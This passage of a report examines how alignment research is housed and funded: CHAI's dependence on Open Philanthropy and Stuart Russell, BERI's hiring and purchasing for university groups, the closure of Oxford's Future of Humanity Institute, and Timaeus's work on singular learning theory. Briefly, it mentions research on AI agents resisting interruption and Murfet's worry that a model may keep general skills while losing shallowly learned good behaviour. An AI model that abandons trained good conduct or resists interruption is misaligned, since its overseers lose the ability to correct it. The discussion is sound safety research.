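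Universities are still opening such centers. The University of California San Diego announced one for AI agents in October 2026. It brings together researchers from computing, data science, the arts and the humanities (Fox, *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence*). This center and the one at Binghamton are too new to have a research record to compare with CHAI's.

### Dependence on one professor and one donor

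Critics of hosted centers can argue that they are really one professor's group funded by one donor. CHAI largely fits the funding part of this description. Open Philanthropy gave it $17.1 million. By June 2022 it had also received nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and just over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which puts Open Philanthropy's share of the three donors' total at about 95 percent. CHAI's *About* also lists the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and a University of California technology center as sponsors. Adding all of the roughly $2.1 million in other grants that Russell had in 2016 lowers Open Philanthropy's share only to about 85 percent.

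Other donors' judgments were not always fully independent. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI* recommends CHAI partly because Open Philanthropy did. Government funding came late and was small, and CHAI held its first government-funded workshop in October 2022. The Carnegie Mellon center has the same funder, so it doesn't make the field as a whole less dependent on that funder.

A hosted center has some protection that a nonprofit lacks. If CHAI lost all its philanthropic funding, Russell and Dragan would keep their Berkeley posts. Even if the center closed, they could continue to work on assistance games with any students they could support, though probably in a smaller group. The postdocs, engineers and workshops would be much more vulnerable.

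CHAI also depends heavily on Russell. Of the seven research fellows listed on its website, five work with him or name him as their mentor. He has many other duties, including directing a Berkeley center on ethics and science, and he took part in hundreds of talks and media appearances in the year to May 2023. This public work was part of CHAI's mission, but it left him less time for research and supervision, so a professor who is given a center may not gain time for theory.

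The other professors could keep CHAI running successfully at Berkeley after Russell leaves, but the work that first attracted Open Philanthropy might become a smaller part of it. Two of its newer faculty members, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, work mainly on health, inequality and public policy. These are reasonable subjects for a center that wants AI to benefit people, but a donor who cares mainly about alignment theory might not want to fund them.

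A university can also close a center, as Oxford did with its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Donors who want a center to outlast its founder could make part of their support conditional on the center having a second senior alignment researcher, preferably one with tenure. An endowed professorship, whose salary comes from the income on a permanent fund, would protect the subject better than another five-year grant. If the fund paid out 4 percent a year, for example, $10 million would produce $400,000, enough for a professor and perhaps a student or two. The $10 million endowment would be smaller than the $12 million renewal, but it would also support a far smaller group.

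## Nonprofits that spend and hire for university groups

Even a well-funded center such as CHAI has to follow its university's procedures when it hires an engineer or buys computers. A support nonprofit can do both for the center with money that never enters the university's accounts. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) has worked this way since 2017 and now supports more than 100 groups and projects. It can hire an engineer or buy a computer for a group quickly, but it cannot provide permanent academic posts. The only figures on whether BERI's help leads to research that would not have happened without it come from a small survey of the people it helped.

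### Why donors paid for BERI

Andrew Critch founded BERI to support researchers who study existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. One of the first grants it received was $14,838 in March 2017. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017), BERI was independent of any university so that it could help several organizations and act faster than a university could.

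Open Philanthropy gave a similar reason for a much larger grant that July. In *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017), it said its impression was that academic institutions often have difficulty spending money flexibly on technical and administrative support. BERI had already helped CHAI with its website and events, and Open Philanthropy thought BERI might later hire research engineers, software developers or illustrators.

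### Hiring an engineer

A professor with money to pay a programmer for a year usually has to fit the job into a university staff category with its own pay scale, then wait for the human resources office to approve and advertise it. A consulting contract may be quicker, but the length of the work can be capped. Berkeley Lab, whose rules are separate from the Berkeley campus's, pays an individual consultant for at most 90 days a year, well short of a full year's work, and adds about 24 percent for purchasing overhead. At a hypothetical $800 a day, 90 days would cost $72,000 plus $17,280 in overhead.

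The Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst wanted a software library that would make it easier to build safety constraints into machine learning systems. The Long-Term Future Fund made a grant for the project, and BERI advertised a full-time engineering job with at least one year of funding. BERI also fills much smaller jobs. In April 2026 it was looking for an assistant for the Princeton laboratory of Jaime Fernández Fisac, who had worked on assistance games as a student at Berkeley. The assistant would start at 10 hours a week for $35 to $50 an hour, or $9,100 to $13,000 over six months.

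BERI runs the hiring process and pays the new hire, who works in the research group and has no role in running BERI. The professor gains a colleague without having to employ them, and the university doesn't have to create a staff post.

BERI did not say in the Massachusetts advertisement who would own the library. Under American copyright law, an employer normally owns the code its employees write as part of their jobs, while a contractor keeps the copyright unless a written agreement transfers it. By default, BERI would own its engineer's code, even if the engineer wrote it at a university to a professor's design. An open license would solve most of the practical problems. Patent ownership depends more on what each person has signed, as Stanford found in its case against Roche.

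### Buying computing

A professor who buys processors through a university usually cannot take them to another job. The University of Illinois' *How do I know where title vests?* says that equipment bought with a sponsor's money generally belongs to the university, unless the award's terms give it to the sponsor. BERI can instead pay a cloud company's bill or buy the machines itself. It owns any machines it buys until it gives them away, so a group that moved might be able to keep using them. But a university may not want to house, power and secure machines it doesn't own.

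Much of what BERI buys is ordinary. In a 2023 call for applications, BERI listed equipment, software, food and an Uber account for travel among its common services. In a later post about the job, BERI's deputy director from about that time reported spending 35 percent of a year's work on direct support for university groups, including hiring rounds, reimbursements and purchases. In a 2,000-hour year, that is 700 hours, or about 19 hours for each of BERI's 37 groups in early 2024. The executive director's time would add to this, but most groups probably got only occasional help with particular tasks.

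### BERI's grants for work with CHAI

Open Philanthropy paid for CHAI's support through BERI as well as giving money to the center itself.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | Contractors and part-time staff for CHAI, and BERI's core staff |
| November 2019 | $705,000 over two years | One year of machine learning researchers hired by BERI, and two years of support for CHAI |
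| Probably February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster for CHAI, other computing and a part-time system administrator |
| Later | $500,000 over two years, raised to $1,050,000 in 2025 | Interns' stipends, software and computing |

The four grants total about $3.3 million, not counting another in January 2019. That is less than a fifth of the $17.7 million that Open Philanthropy gave CHAI directly, but it paid for things that CHAI particularly lacked. Open Philanthropy included the administrator's wages in the cluster grant, so the students did not have to maintain the cluster. It did not specify whether BERI or the university would own the machines.

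This kind of help can be temporary. In the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy funded the machine learning researchers for only one year, half as long as the rest of the grant. A theorist might spend that year working out which experiment to run. Other donors also supported CHAI, including the Future of Life Institute, which lists the collaboration in its *2023 Grants*.

### How many groups BERI supports

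BERI's published counts have grown quickly, but they don't all cover the same things.

| Date | Number | What BERI counted |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 14 | University collaborations |
| July 2022 | 22 | Research groups |
| January 2024 | 37 | University groups |
| April 2026 | More than 115 | Active collaborations, in 15 countries |
| 2026 | More than 150 | Groups and projects supported |

The July 2022 figure comes from *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director*, a forum post by BERI's director under the name sawyer (2022). The January 2024 count comes from BERI (2024), and two people ran the organization at that time. BERI's 2026 website also gives the number of research groups and projects as over 115 in one place and over 105 in another. The figure of 150 probably includes finished collaborations, and the lowest figure may be out of date.

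The recent counts include fellowships, policy initiatives and fiscally sponsored projects, which operate under BERI's legal status because they have no charity of their own. BERI's work for universities has therefore grown less than the rise from 37 to more than 115 suggests.

BERI's spending on university groups is also hard to determine. Its website reports more than $33 million in program spending since 2017. In 2022 BERI put its administrative and operational support at just over $4 million, and by mid-2023 the figure was over $6 million. The $33 million probably includes other kinds of spending, such as early grants to nonprofits. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists $1 million to the Center for Applied Rationality alone, most of it toward a permanent venue. BERI also reported more than $8.26 million "in grants in 2025", but it is unclear whether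 BERI received or gave that money.

### Trial collaborators

In 2023 BERI invited research groups and individual academics to apply by August 31 to become trial collaborators, who receive its services free. Applicants needed a university affiliation and research that fitted BERI's mission of improving humanity's long-term prospects, but they didn't need an existing connection at BERI. BERI did not publish a scoring system with the call, so its staff had wide discretion over who qualified.

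BERI took on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any earlier year. Open Philanthropy then gave it $70,000 to enlarge the 2024 group. The program could suit a mathematician newly interested in alignment, because one person can apply without first persuading a department to open a center. However, BERI's free services do not necessarily include money for an engineer. The Massachusetts job needed its own grant, and BERI made any extension of the Princeton job conditional on raising more money.

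### Shared computing

Some donors provide computing to many groups at once, which is simpler than buying a cluster for each. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, has a cluster of 80 Nvidia A100 AI chips that outside safety researchers can use. If 20 groups shared them equally, each would have the equivalent of four chips running continuously, which is enough to test a theorem on small networks but far too little to train a frontier model. Sharing suits theorists because a group that spends six months on a proof leaves the chips free for others. The drawback is that the nonprofit decides who gets access and when.

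Nvidia has promised British researchers far more. *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (trend.at, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, pledged computing worth $250 million on October 14, 2026. *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that Nvidia will provide $50 million a year for five years through its British cloud partners. At a hypothetical price of $2 per processor-hour, $50 million would keep about 2,850 processors running all year. The real number depends on how Nvidia prices its donation.

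Recipients of Nvidia's donated computing include Imperial College London and a research laboratory that Imperial, Oxford and University College London founded together. Imperial has not announced which projects will benefit. Nvidia intends the computing for research on the safety and security of AI agents, so a theorist who studies how small networks learn may not qualify. Because Nvidia is a company that sells chips to AI developers, this is a corporate donation to universities and not strictly a hybrid arrangement.

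Neither the cluster nor the pledge solves the shortage of engineers. A mathematician who cannot write training code gains little from free processors, but BERI can hire someone to write the code.

### University control and liability

A university could reasonably object to staff and equipment that do not appear in its accounts. A programmer employed by BERI and one employed by the university might do the same job in the same office with different pay, benefits and complaints procedures. The university would also receive no overhead on the BERI programmer's salary. Berkeley Lab forbids its staff to use consultants to get around employment rules or pay limits. That rule does not cover BERI employees, but a university administrator could have the same concern about them.

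No university appears to have objected publicly to BERI's spending. This is modest evidence that most universities tolerate it, since BERI has worked openly with several large ones for years. But a university could object without announcing it, for example by refusing a campus login to someone BERI hired.

Legal responsibility is harder to settle. An older description of BERI on the EA Forum said it took on "ethical and legal responsibility" for important projects. In July 2022, sawyer (2022) replaced this with a description of free services and support for university groups. The edit did not change anybody's legal duties. As the employer, BERI would normally be responsible for wages, payroll taxes and employment claims, while the university would remain responsible for its buildings and students. If a BERI engineer leaked confidential data from a university server, both BERI and the university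 might face claims. They would do better to agree in writing beforehand which risks each will insure.

BERI has a code of conduct for its employees and contractors, who can complain anonymously to an outside mediator. This matters because an engineer may depend on a professor for daily work and on BERI for pay, and BERI has a reason to keep the professor happy.

### Dependence on donors and on the host university

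BERI had received about $17 million by July 2022, based on the figures in EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave more than $7 million and Open Philanthropy gave more than $3.3 million, together about 60 percent of the total. Later donations are harder to trace. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which draws on tax filings, lists $19.6 million in grants from 2020 to 2024. Two-thirds came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages money for many donors, so the filings do not show how many people gave that money. BERI's *Transparency* names donors only if they gave permission.

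Grants through that foundation fell from $4.8 million in 2023 to $1.5 million in 2024. Other donors gave more, but the total fell from about $6.4 million to $4.5 million. Some 2024 grants may be missing from these figures because filings appear late. Charities may also have to return donations. After settlement proceedings, BERI returned all the money it had received from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. A charity that had already spent such a donation on engineers' salaries would have to find the money elsewhere.

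BERI also depends on very few staff. In April 2026 it advertised for a deputy director who would eventually run the organization, and said the job combined what would be five or six roles elsewhere. If BERI closed, more than 100 collaborations would need another way to pay people and buy things.

BERI can provide money and administration from outside a university, but it cannot create a tenure-track post, admit a doctoral student or overrule a dean who freezes hiring. It supported Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute but had no power to stop the university from closing it. BERI's support can also depend on a group's ties to its university. One person BERI had helped became ineligible after leaving their organization and had to move the project's operations elsewhere.

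### Research that would not have happened otherwise

The best available evidence is BERI's January 2022 survey. BERI sent it to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, and received 28 anonymous replies. On average, respondents said that 35 percent of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54 percent would have happened more slowly or with more effort. One respondent said BERI helped with procedures that were "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible".

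The averages give each person equal weight, so someone with one small project counts as much as someone with ten. BERI also chose mainly people it had helped recently, and those who liked the service may have been more willing to reply. Even under the deliberately harsh assumption that the 30 people who did not reply would all have answered zero, the 35 percent would fall only to about 17 percent.

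The larger uncertainty is what counts as a project. A workshop, a website and a year of experiments could each be one, and the survey did not measure whether any of them led to a paper or a new result. Respondents also had to guess what would have happened without BERI, and a professor who remembers months of paperwork may underestimate how hard they would have tried to find another way.

The claim that BERI saves time is more convincing than the claim that it makes new research possible. Respondents could compare its service with university procedures they knew well, and only one of the 23 who answered a question about harm said BERI had made any projects slower or more difficult. The evidence is weaker still for alignment theory, because BERI did not separate theorists from the other researchers it helped.

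BERI could test its effect better by comparing the groups it narrowly accepted to its trial program with those it narrowly rejected. It could count how many of each had hired an engineer, finished the planned experiment or published a paper within two years. The accepted and rejected groups would still differ somewhat, and there may be too few of them for a precise answer, but the rejected ones would show what professors get done when they have to use the university's own channels.

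## The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

BERI could pay people to help the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), but only Oxford could give FHI's researchers university contracts. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on April 16, 2024, with much of a £13.3 million grant unspent. The dates suggest that FHI grew faster than the faculty was able or willing to administer, but almost all the evidence comes from FHI's own staff.

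The longest insider account is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), by Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed. Sandberg warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough wrote an independent history, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, for the magazine Asterisk in November 2024 and expanded it into a chapter of his book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025). Ough interviewed many former staff, but the faculty's chair declined to comment and the university answered detailed questions with a general statement.

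### Funding and hiring before the freeze

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project, with money from a gift of more than £70 million to Oxford by James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur. At first FHI had three paid researchers besides Bostrom. It studied threats to humanity's survival and the ethics of new technologies. It hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. Armstrong later co-wrote a paper on agents that people can safely interrupt, a problem close to CHAI's off-switch game. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the institute famous, and its funding then grew quickly.

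| Period | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | James Martin's school at Oxford | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | The same school's program on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private donors | £0.76 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1.8 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

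The 2018 grant was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given altogether by 2016. According to Sandberg, it came from the largest donation the Faculty of Philosophy had ever received. FHI also won a €2 million grant from the European Research Council.

FHI's researchers did not have to teach. Most had contracts of two or three years, and about 30 percent were offered an extension. Sandberg explains that Oxford made it almost impossible to fire anyone, so short contracts let FHI risk hiring unusual people. Pablo (2024) posted the final report on the EA Forum, where the philosopher Richard Chappell objected that short contracts also exclude mid-career academics, who would not give up a tenured post for one.

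The faculty influenced hiring long before the freeze. Its members sat on appointment panels, and new staff had to fit Oxford's pay scales. FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior researchers whose subject belonged to another faculty, or anyone without a conventional academic background. This seriously limited an institute that wanted computer scientists and mathematicians as well as philosophers. Even so, FHI had about 40 staff just before the pandemic, most of them not philosophers, and according to Ough it had become larger than the faculty that housed it.

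### From the freeze to the closure

FHI staff told Ough that relations with the faculty worsened after a new chair arrived in 2018. The freeze on hiring and fundraising followed in 2020. Sandberg attributes the freeze to the faculty, while Ough attributes it to the university, so it is unclear who made the decision. Oxford occasionally allowed exceptions after negotiation.

Short contracts made the freeze much more damaging. If all 40 staff were on first contracts averaging two and a half years, about 16 contracts would end in the first year. If 30 percent of those people stayed, 11 would leave. Without hiring, FHI would shrink to about 21 people in two years. The actual decline was less regular because some senior researchers stayed for more than a decade and entire teams left together. In *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg wrote that the short contracts "really bit us once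 we could not hire".

FHI's largest team, which studied AI governance, left in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and staff told Ough that the university reacted badly. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led a two-year program for young researchers, resigned. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described a director who delegated badly and put research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Someone passed the letter to the faculty, which Bostrom believes set FHI back by about a year.

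By June 2022 FHI's staff had shrunk to its 2017 size. Tanya Singh, who had run much of the institute's administration, left that month, and the faculty lent FHI an administrator for a fraction of Singh's hours. Senior staff discussed appointing a chief executive to manage FHI while Bostrom directed its research. They also considered joining an Oxford college, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded, partly because staff valued their connection with Oxford.

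In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who needed Hammond's computer back.

### Complaints against the faculty and against the institute

Sandberg blames the decline on "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The best-known example is a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. Carrick Flynn, who worked in FHI's administration, had to read and write 308 emails before the institute could spend it. At three minutes an email, that is more than 15 hours of work.

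A second example involved a team led by Jan Kulveit, which forecast the spread of COVID-19 during the first wave and wanted to extend the forecasts to the whole world. A donor offered the money, but the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the team planned to hire outside software engineers, and FHI lost the project. Alignment theorists who want a university to pay for engineers could face the same difficulty.

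Sandberg also says that FHI invested too little in university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty, misjudged several times how other parts of the university would receive its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. These admissions are more convincing than Sandberg's complaints about Oxford because they criticize Sandberg's own institute.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator who dealt with the faculty for four years and left before the freeze, is harsher. In the discussion Pablo started, Ó hÉigeartaigh predicted that Bostrom's poor handling of the faculty would prove the largest single cause of the closure. He also criticized FHI for praising administrators who worked extreme hours instead of fixing the problems that made those hours necessary. Singh sometimes worked 22 hours a day.

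The offenses Ough heard about were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and traveled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. Such mistakes would not normally justify closing an institute, but a small faculty office that has to correct them for 40 people may well lose patience.

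### What Bostrom and Oxford have said

Bostrom told Ough that the faculty had "a very different cultural mindset". By this account, philosophers were used to replacing a retiring specialist in ancient philosophy with another, while FHI wanted to hire quickly as its questions changed. Bostrom also regretted not closing the institute in 2019 or 2020, when new rules and procedures were multiplying. According to Bostrom, the university's stated reason for the closure was that it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI.

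Oxford's public statements give no specific reason. The university told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. In Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, a spokesperson called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers for their important contribution.

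No philosopher from the faculty's side appears to have explained the freeze publicly, so the most useful evidence is missing, such as how many hours faculty administrators spent on FHI and what they asked it to change. An Oxford academic from another department told Ough, anonymously, that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI. Another academic, who had links to the faculty, told Ough that paperwork had caused the institute's closure. Chappell found a freeze on fundraising extremely unusual.

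### The 2023 email controversy

In January 2023 Bostrom learned that somebody was searching the archives of a 1990s mailing list for embarrassing material. He then published and repudiated, in *Apology for an Old Email*, a 1996 message that contained a racial slur and a racist claim about intelligence. Some FHI staff thought the apology itself was insensitive. According to The College Fix, an Oxford representative condemned the views in the message "in the strongest terms possible" and confirmed an investigation.

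Oxford suspended Bostrom and banned all contact with colleagues during the investigation. On August 10, 2023, the university concluded that Bostrom was not a racist and that the apology was sincere, and Bostrom returned to work. The decision not to renew the contracts came a few months later.

The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years earlier. Its effect on the final decision is unknown. Bostrom reports that he asked the university whether the email and the decision were connected, and that it said no. Oxford has not contradicted this, but a university would have reasons to say no even if they were connected. The suspension did some harm. Staff wanted to know what would happen to FHI, but Ough heard that the university would discuss this only with the director, whom it had suspended.

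### Four explanations for the closure

If the main problem was a *mismatch of disciplines*, conflict should have grown as FHI hired more people from other fields, and a move to another department should have solved it. FHI did become less philosophical as it grew. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group in the same faculty, was still open in November 2024. However, FHI had survived in the faculty for 15 years before the freeze. Its staff also suspected the philosophers of blocking the move to physics. The philosophers would have had little reason to do so if their only objection was that FHI belonged elsewhere.

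*Administrative friction* predicts a crisis soon after rapid growth, and a first response that limits new work instead of ending existing work. The dates fit well, since the largest grant arrived in 2018, staff numbers peaked in about 2019 and the freeze began in 2020. At a 2019 brainstorming session on threats to FHI, many staff suggested some form of administrative obstruction, and some mentioned a hiring freeze, according to a participant who spoke to Ough. "Operational bandwidth" also supports this explanation. Friction is a weaker explanation for the decision in late 2023, when FHI was much smaller, although by then it had also lost its most experienced administrators.

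If *personal and reputational conflict* explains the closure, the turning points should fall near quarrels and scandals. The new chair arrived two years before the freeze, so that change may have contributed. Cotton-Barratt's letter, the old email and the collapse of FTX in late 2022 all came after the freeze and can explain only why relations never recovered. The FTX collapse embarrassed FHI because the exchange's founder had been a prominent donor to causes close to the institute's. Reputation could have mattered a great deal in late 2023, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

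The last possibility is that *the faculty had little interest in money it could not use*. Such a faculty would turn down grants, and a large donor would have little influence over it. The fundraising freeze and the failed appeal to the vice-chancellor are both consistent with this explanation. The grants paid for FHI's research and did little for the faculty's own teaching posts. If Open Philanthropy's later 10 percent limit on overhead applied to the £13.3 million, at most £1.2 million of it was for Oxford's general costs. But an overworked faculty that wanted the money would also have refused new grants. An overworked faculty would probably have accepted an offer to pay for more administrators, so such an offer could have distinguished the two explanations. There is no public record of one.

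Friction best explains how FHI's decline began, but the reason for the final decision to close it is much less certain. Several causes may each have been enough. Toby Ord, a philosopher who had worked at FHI since its early years, told colleagues at a farewell gathering that its death had been "over-determined".

### How a host can block a center that has money

FHI was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, not a separate organization. A donor's money went to the university, and the faculty then had to make it available in FHI's account. Each new researcher needed an approved post, an appointment panel and a university contract. A delay or refusal at any of these steps could stop a hire, even if the donor and the director both wanted it.

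A center's size therefore depends on the smaller of two numbers. If it has M pounds a year, each researcher costs c and the host approves P posts, the center can employ

min(M/c, P)

people. Suppose a £13.3 million grant covers five years and each researcher costs £80,000 a year including overhead. The money would pay for 33 people. If the faculty approves only 12 posts, the center employs 12 and leaves about £1.7 million a year unspent. Doubling the grant would not add a single researcher.

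The host faculty's power to approve contracts amounts to a veto over the center. When most contracts last two or three years, the faculty can close the center without announcing it by approving no new ones. Donors have little leverage over the faculty, because withdrawing their money would hurt the center more. CHAI is less exposed because its senior members hold regular professorships.

A university has good reasons to control appointments. It is the legal employer, so it has to deal with complaints, accidents and redundancies, and it may still have obligations to staff after a grant ends. A center that wanted complete freedom to hire would be asking the university to accept those risks without control over them.

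Donors and directors could still reduce the danger before a grant begins. The university could agree in writing to a minimum number of posts and a deadline for each hiring decision. The donor could pay for the faculty administrators the center will need. It could release the rest of the money as posts are filled, much as Coefficient Giving has made part of Resolution's grant depend on hiring. The agreement could also let researchers take unspent money with them if they move to another institution.

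### What happened to the people and the research

Many of FHI's researchers continued similar work elsewhere. Sandberg joined the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, which is academic but not part of a university, and hoped that its new Mimir Center could become something like FHI for northern Europe. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. Ord moved first to the Oxford Martin School and by 2025 was at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI and is based in Oxford but not affiliated with the university. Bostrom told Ough that he felt he'd had his fill of academia.

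The Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) research topics have outlasted the institute. FHI noted in its closing statement that AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and specialized academic centers now study questions that once had a precarious place in a single philosophy department. Some of this spread happened before the freeze, because FHI deliberately handed over subjects once others had taken them up. The closure still broke up a group whose members had learned to work across disciplines, and one member quoted by Sandberg doubted that an administrator could recreate it by copying its structure.

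Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty of Philosophy, with new staff and a stronger emphasis on classical philosophy. Oxford promised "big-picture thinking" about AI in the announcement, so the faculty evidently had no objection to the topic itself.

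## Timaeus and the University of Melbourne mathematicians

Timaeus started outside a university, unlike the Future of Humanity Institute, which grew inside one that stopped approving its posts. Its founders launched Timaeus in October 2023 to develop theory that mathematicians at the University of Melbourne had begun. Its research director, Daniel Murfet, kept his post at the university until early 2025, when he left for Timaeus. In June 2026, Timaeus's leaders helped found a much larger nonprofit, Resolution. By then the collaborators had extended a measurement first tested on very small networks to models with billions of parameters. It is not yet clear whether the measurement makes any AI system safer.

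### Why neural networks are singular

The Melbourne group worked on singular learning theory (SLT), which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over about 20 years with students and colleagues. SLT covers models in which many settings of the parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) produce the same function.

A model that predicts y from x by the rule y = abx gives y = 6x whether a = 2 and b = 3 or a = 1 and b = 6. Statisticians call such a model singular. In a regular model, such as the straight line y = ax + b, any change to the parameters changes the predictions. Many of the best-known theorems in statistics assume a regular model, but neural networks are singular. In one common design, an engineer could double every parameter that feeds into an artificial neuron and halve every parameter that leads out of it without changing the network's behavior.

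That kind of freedom exists throughout a network, so it reveals little about any particular solution. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet explained that the interesting freedoms differ from one solution to another. The learning coefficient, λ, measures them. In the simplest cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which a small change to the parameters increases the model's error, or loss. For a model with ten parameters, λ is 10/2 = 5 if all of them matter and 8/2 = 4 if two can vary without any effect.

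Real networks need a more general definition. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) bases one on the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the solution's. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. For the loss w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so a tolerance 16 times smaller leaves a sixteenth of the volume. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4, and the same change leaves half of it. A low λ therefore means that many nearby settings work almost as well as the solution. SLT researchers call such a solution simple, even if the network has a huge number of parameters.

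### When the simpler solution wins

Watanabe's theory describes Bayesian learning, in which a learner gives every parameter setting a probability and revises these probabilities as data arrive. A solution's share of the probability depends on its free energy, F. With smaller terms left out, the formula is

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the solution's average loss per example, λ is its learning coefficient and log is the natural logarithm. The solution with the lowest F gets the most probability. Since n grows much faster than log n, simplicity can decide the contest when there are few examples, but accuracy matters more as they accumulate.

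Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this on an 18-parameter network that compresses six numbers into two and then tries to reconstruct the original six. Inside the network, each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane. In one solution, the tips of five arrows form a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In a more accurate solution, the tips of all six form a hexagon. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the network's output, so only 17 of the 18 directions in parameter space matter and λ is 17/2 = 8.5. The pentagon leaves three more parameters free, so its λ is 14/2 = 7.

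| | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, L | 0.06874 | 0.04819 |
| Learning coefficient, λ | 7 | 8.5 |
| F with 100 examples | 39.1 | 44.0 |
| F with 1,000 examples | 117.1 | 106.9 |

The pentagon is more probable with 100 examples and the hexagon with 1,000. The two-term formula puts the switch at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues predicted it at about 600, and when they sampled from the Bayesian probabilities they found it between 600 and 700. The two-term formula therefore gets the direction of the switch right but only roughly estimates the number of examples at which it happens.

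Engineers instead train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a single set of parameters to reduce the loss. Chen and colleagues never saw this kind of training jump from the pentagon to the hexagon, but they did see it move through other solutions in the expected order, with the loss falling and the estimated λ rising at each step. They proposed that every such jump in training has a Bayesian counterpart, but this is still a hypothesis.

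### The Melbourne group before Timaeus

Murfet trained as an algebraic geometer and became interested in deep learning after AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and an early paper on how networks improve with scale. When Murfet first opened Watanabe's book, which applies algebraic geometry to statistics, the idea seemed too strange to be true, and Murfet put the book away until later. Very few people outside Watanabe's circle were studying the theory at the time.

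A university suited this stage of the work because finding λ exactly for one type of model could require a doctoral student to work through difficult geometry. Murfet supervised several students, including Liam Carroll, who finished a master's thesis on the subject in 2021. Susan Wei, a statistician at Melbourne, worked on the paper by Chen and colleagues with support from an early-career award from the Australian Research Council, a government funder, and an unrestricted gift from Google.

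Wei and Edmund Lau, one of Murfet's doctoral students, then tried to estimate λ instead of deriving it. Their method starts from a trained network and takes further training steps with random noise added, while a pull toward the starting point keeps the network nearby. If the average loss during this wandering is barely higher than at the start, the solution is simple. The estimate is

(n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the solution).

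With a million examples, an average rise of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. Murfet told Filan he had been "extremely pessimistic" that anyone would ever estimate λ for a network with 100 million parameters, because sampling accurately from such a network's Bayesian probabilities seemed hopeless. The method may work because λ depends on a few strong signals that even a crude sampler picks up.

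The link to alignment began when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student at University College London, emailed Murfet to ask whether SLT was relevant to it. Murfet at first answered that it was not, but changed position after reading more about alignment. In mid-2023 Murfet outlined an approach, named developmental interpretability, that the future founders of Timaeus and several students helped to develop. Researchers would try to understand a network by watching its internal structure form during training, much as biologists study an embryo.

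This research bears on safety because AI companies teach models to behave well largely by choosing what to train them on. Murfet worries that a model may learn good behavior less deeply than general skills such as planning, and so lose the good behavior but keep the skills when circumstances change. Researchers could detect this risk in advance if they had a reliable measure of how deeply a network holds each piece of structure. In 2024 Murfet called this argument a motivating story without much support yet.

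### From $145,000 to $2.5 million

Timaeus began with a core team of Murfet, Gietelink Oldenziel, executive director Jesse Hoogland, and Stan van Wingerden, who ran operations and finances. Hoogland and van Wingerden had master's degrees in theoretical physics and had worked at technology or trading firms. Murfet served as research director while still at the university, a combination that Stanford would normally forbid.

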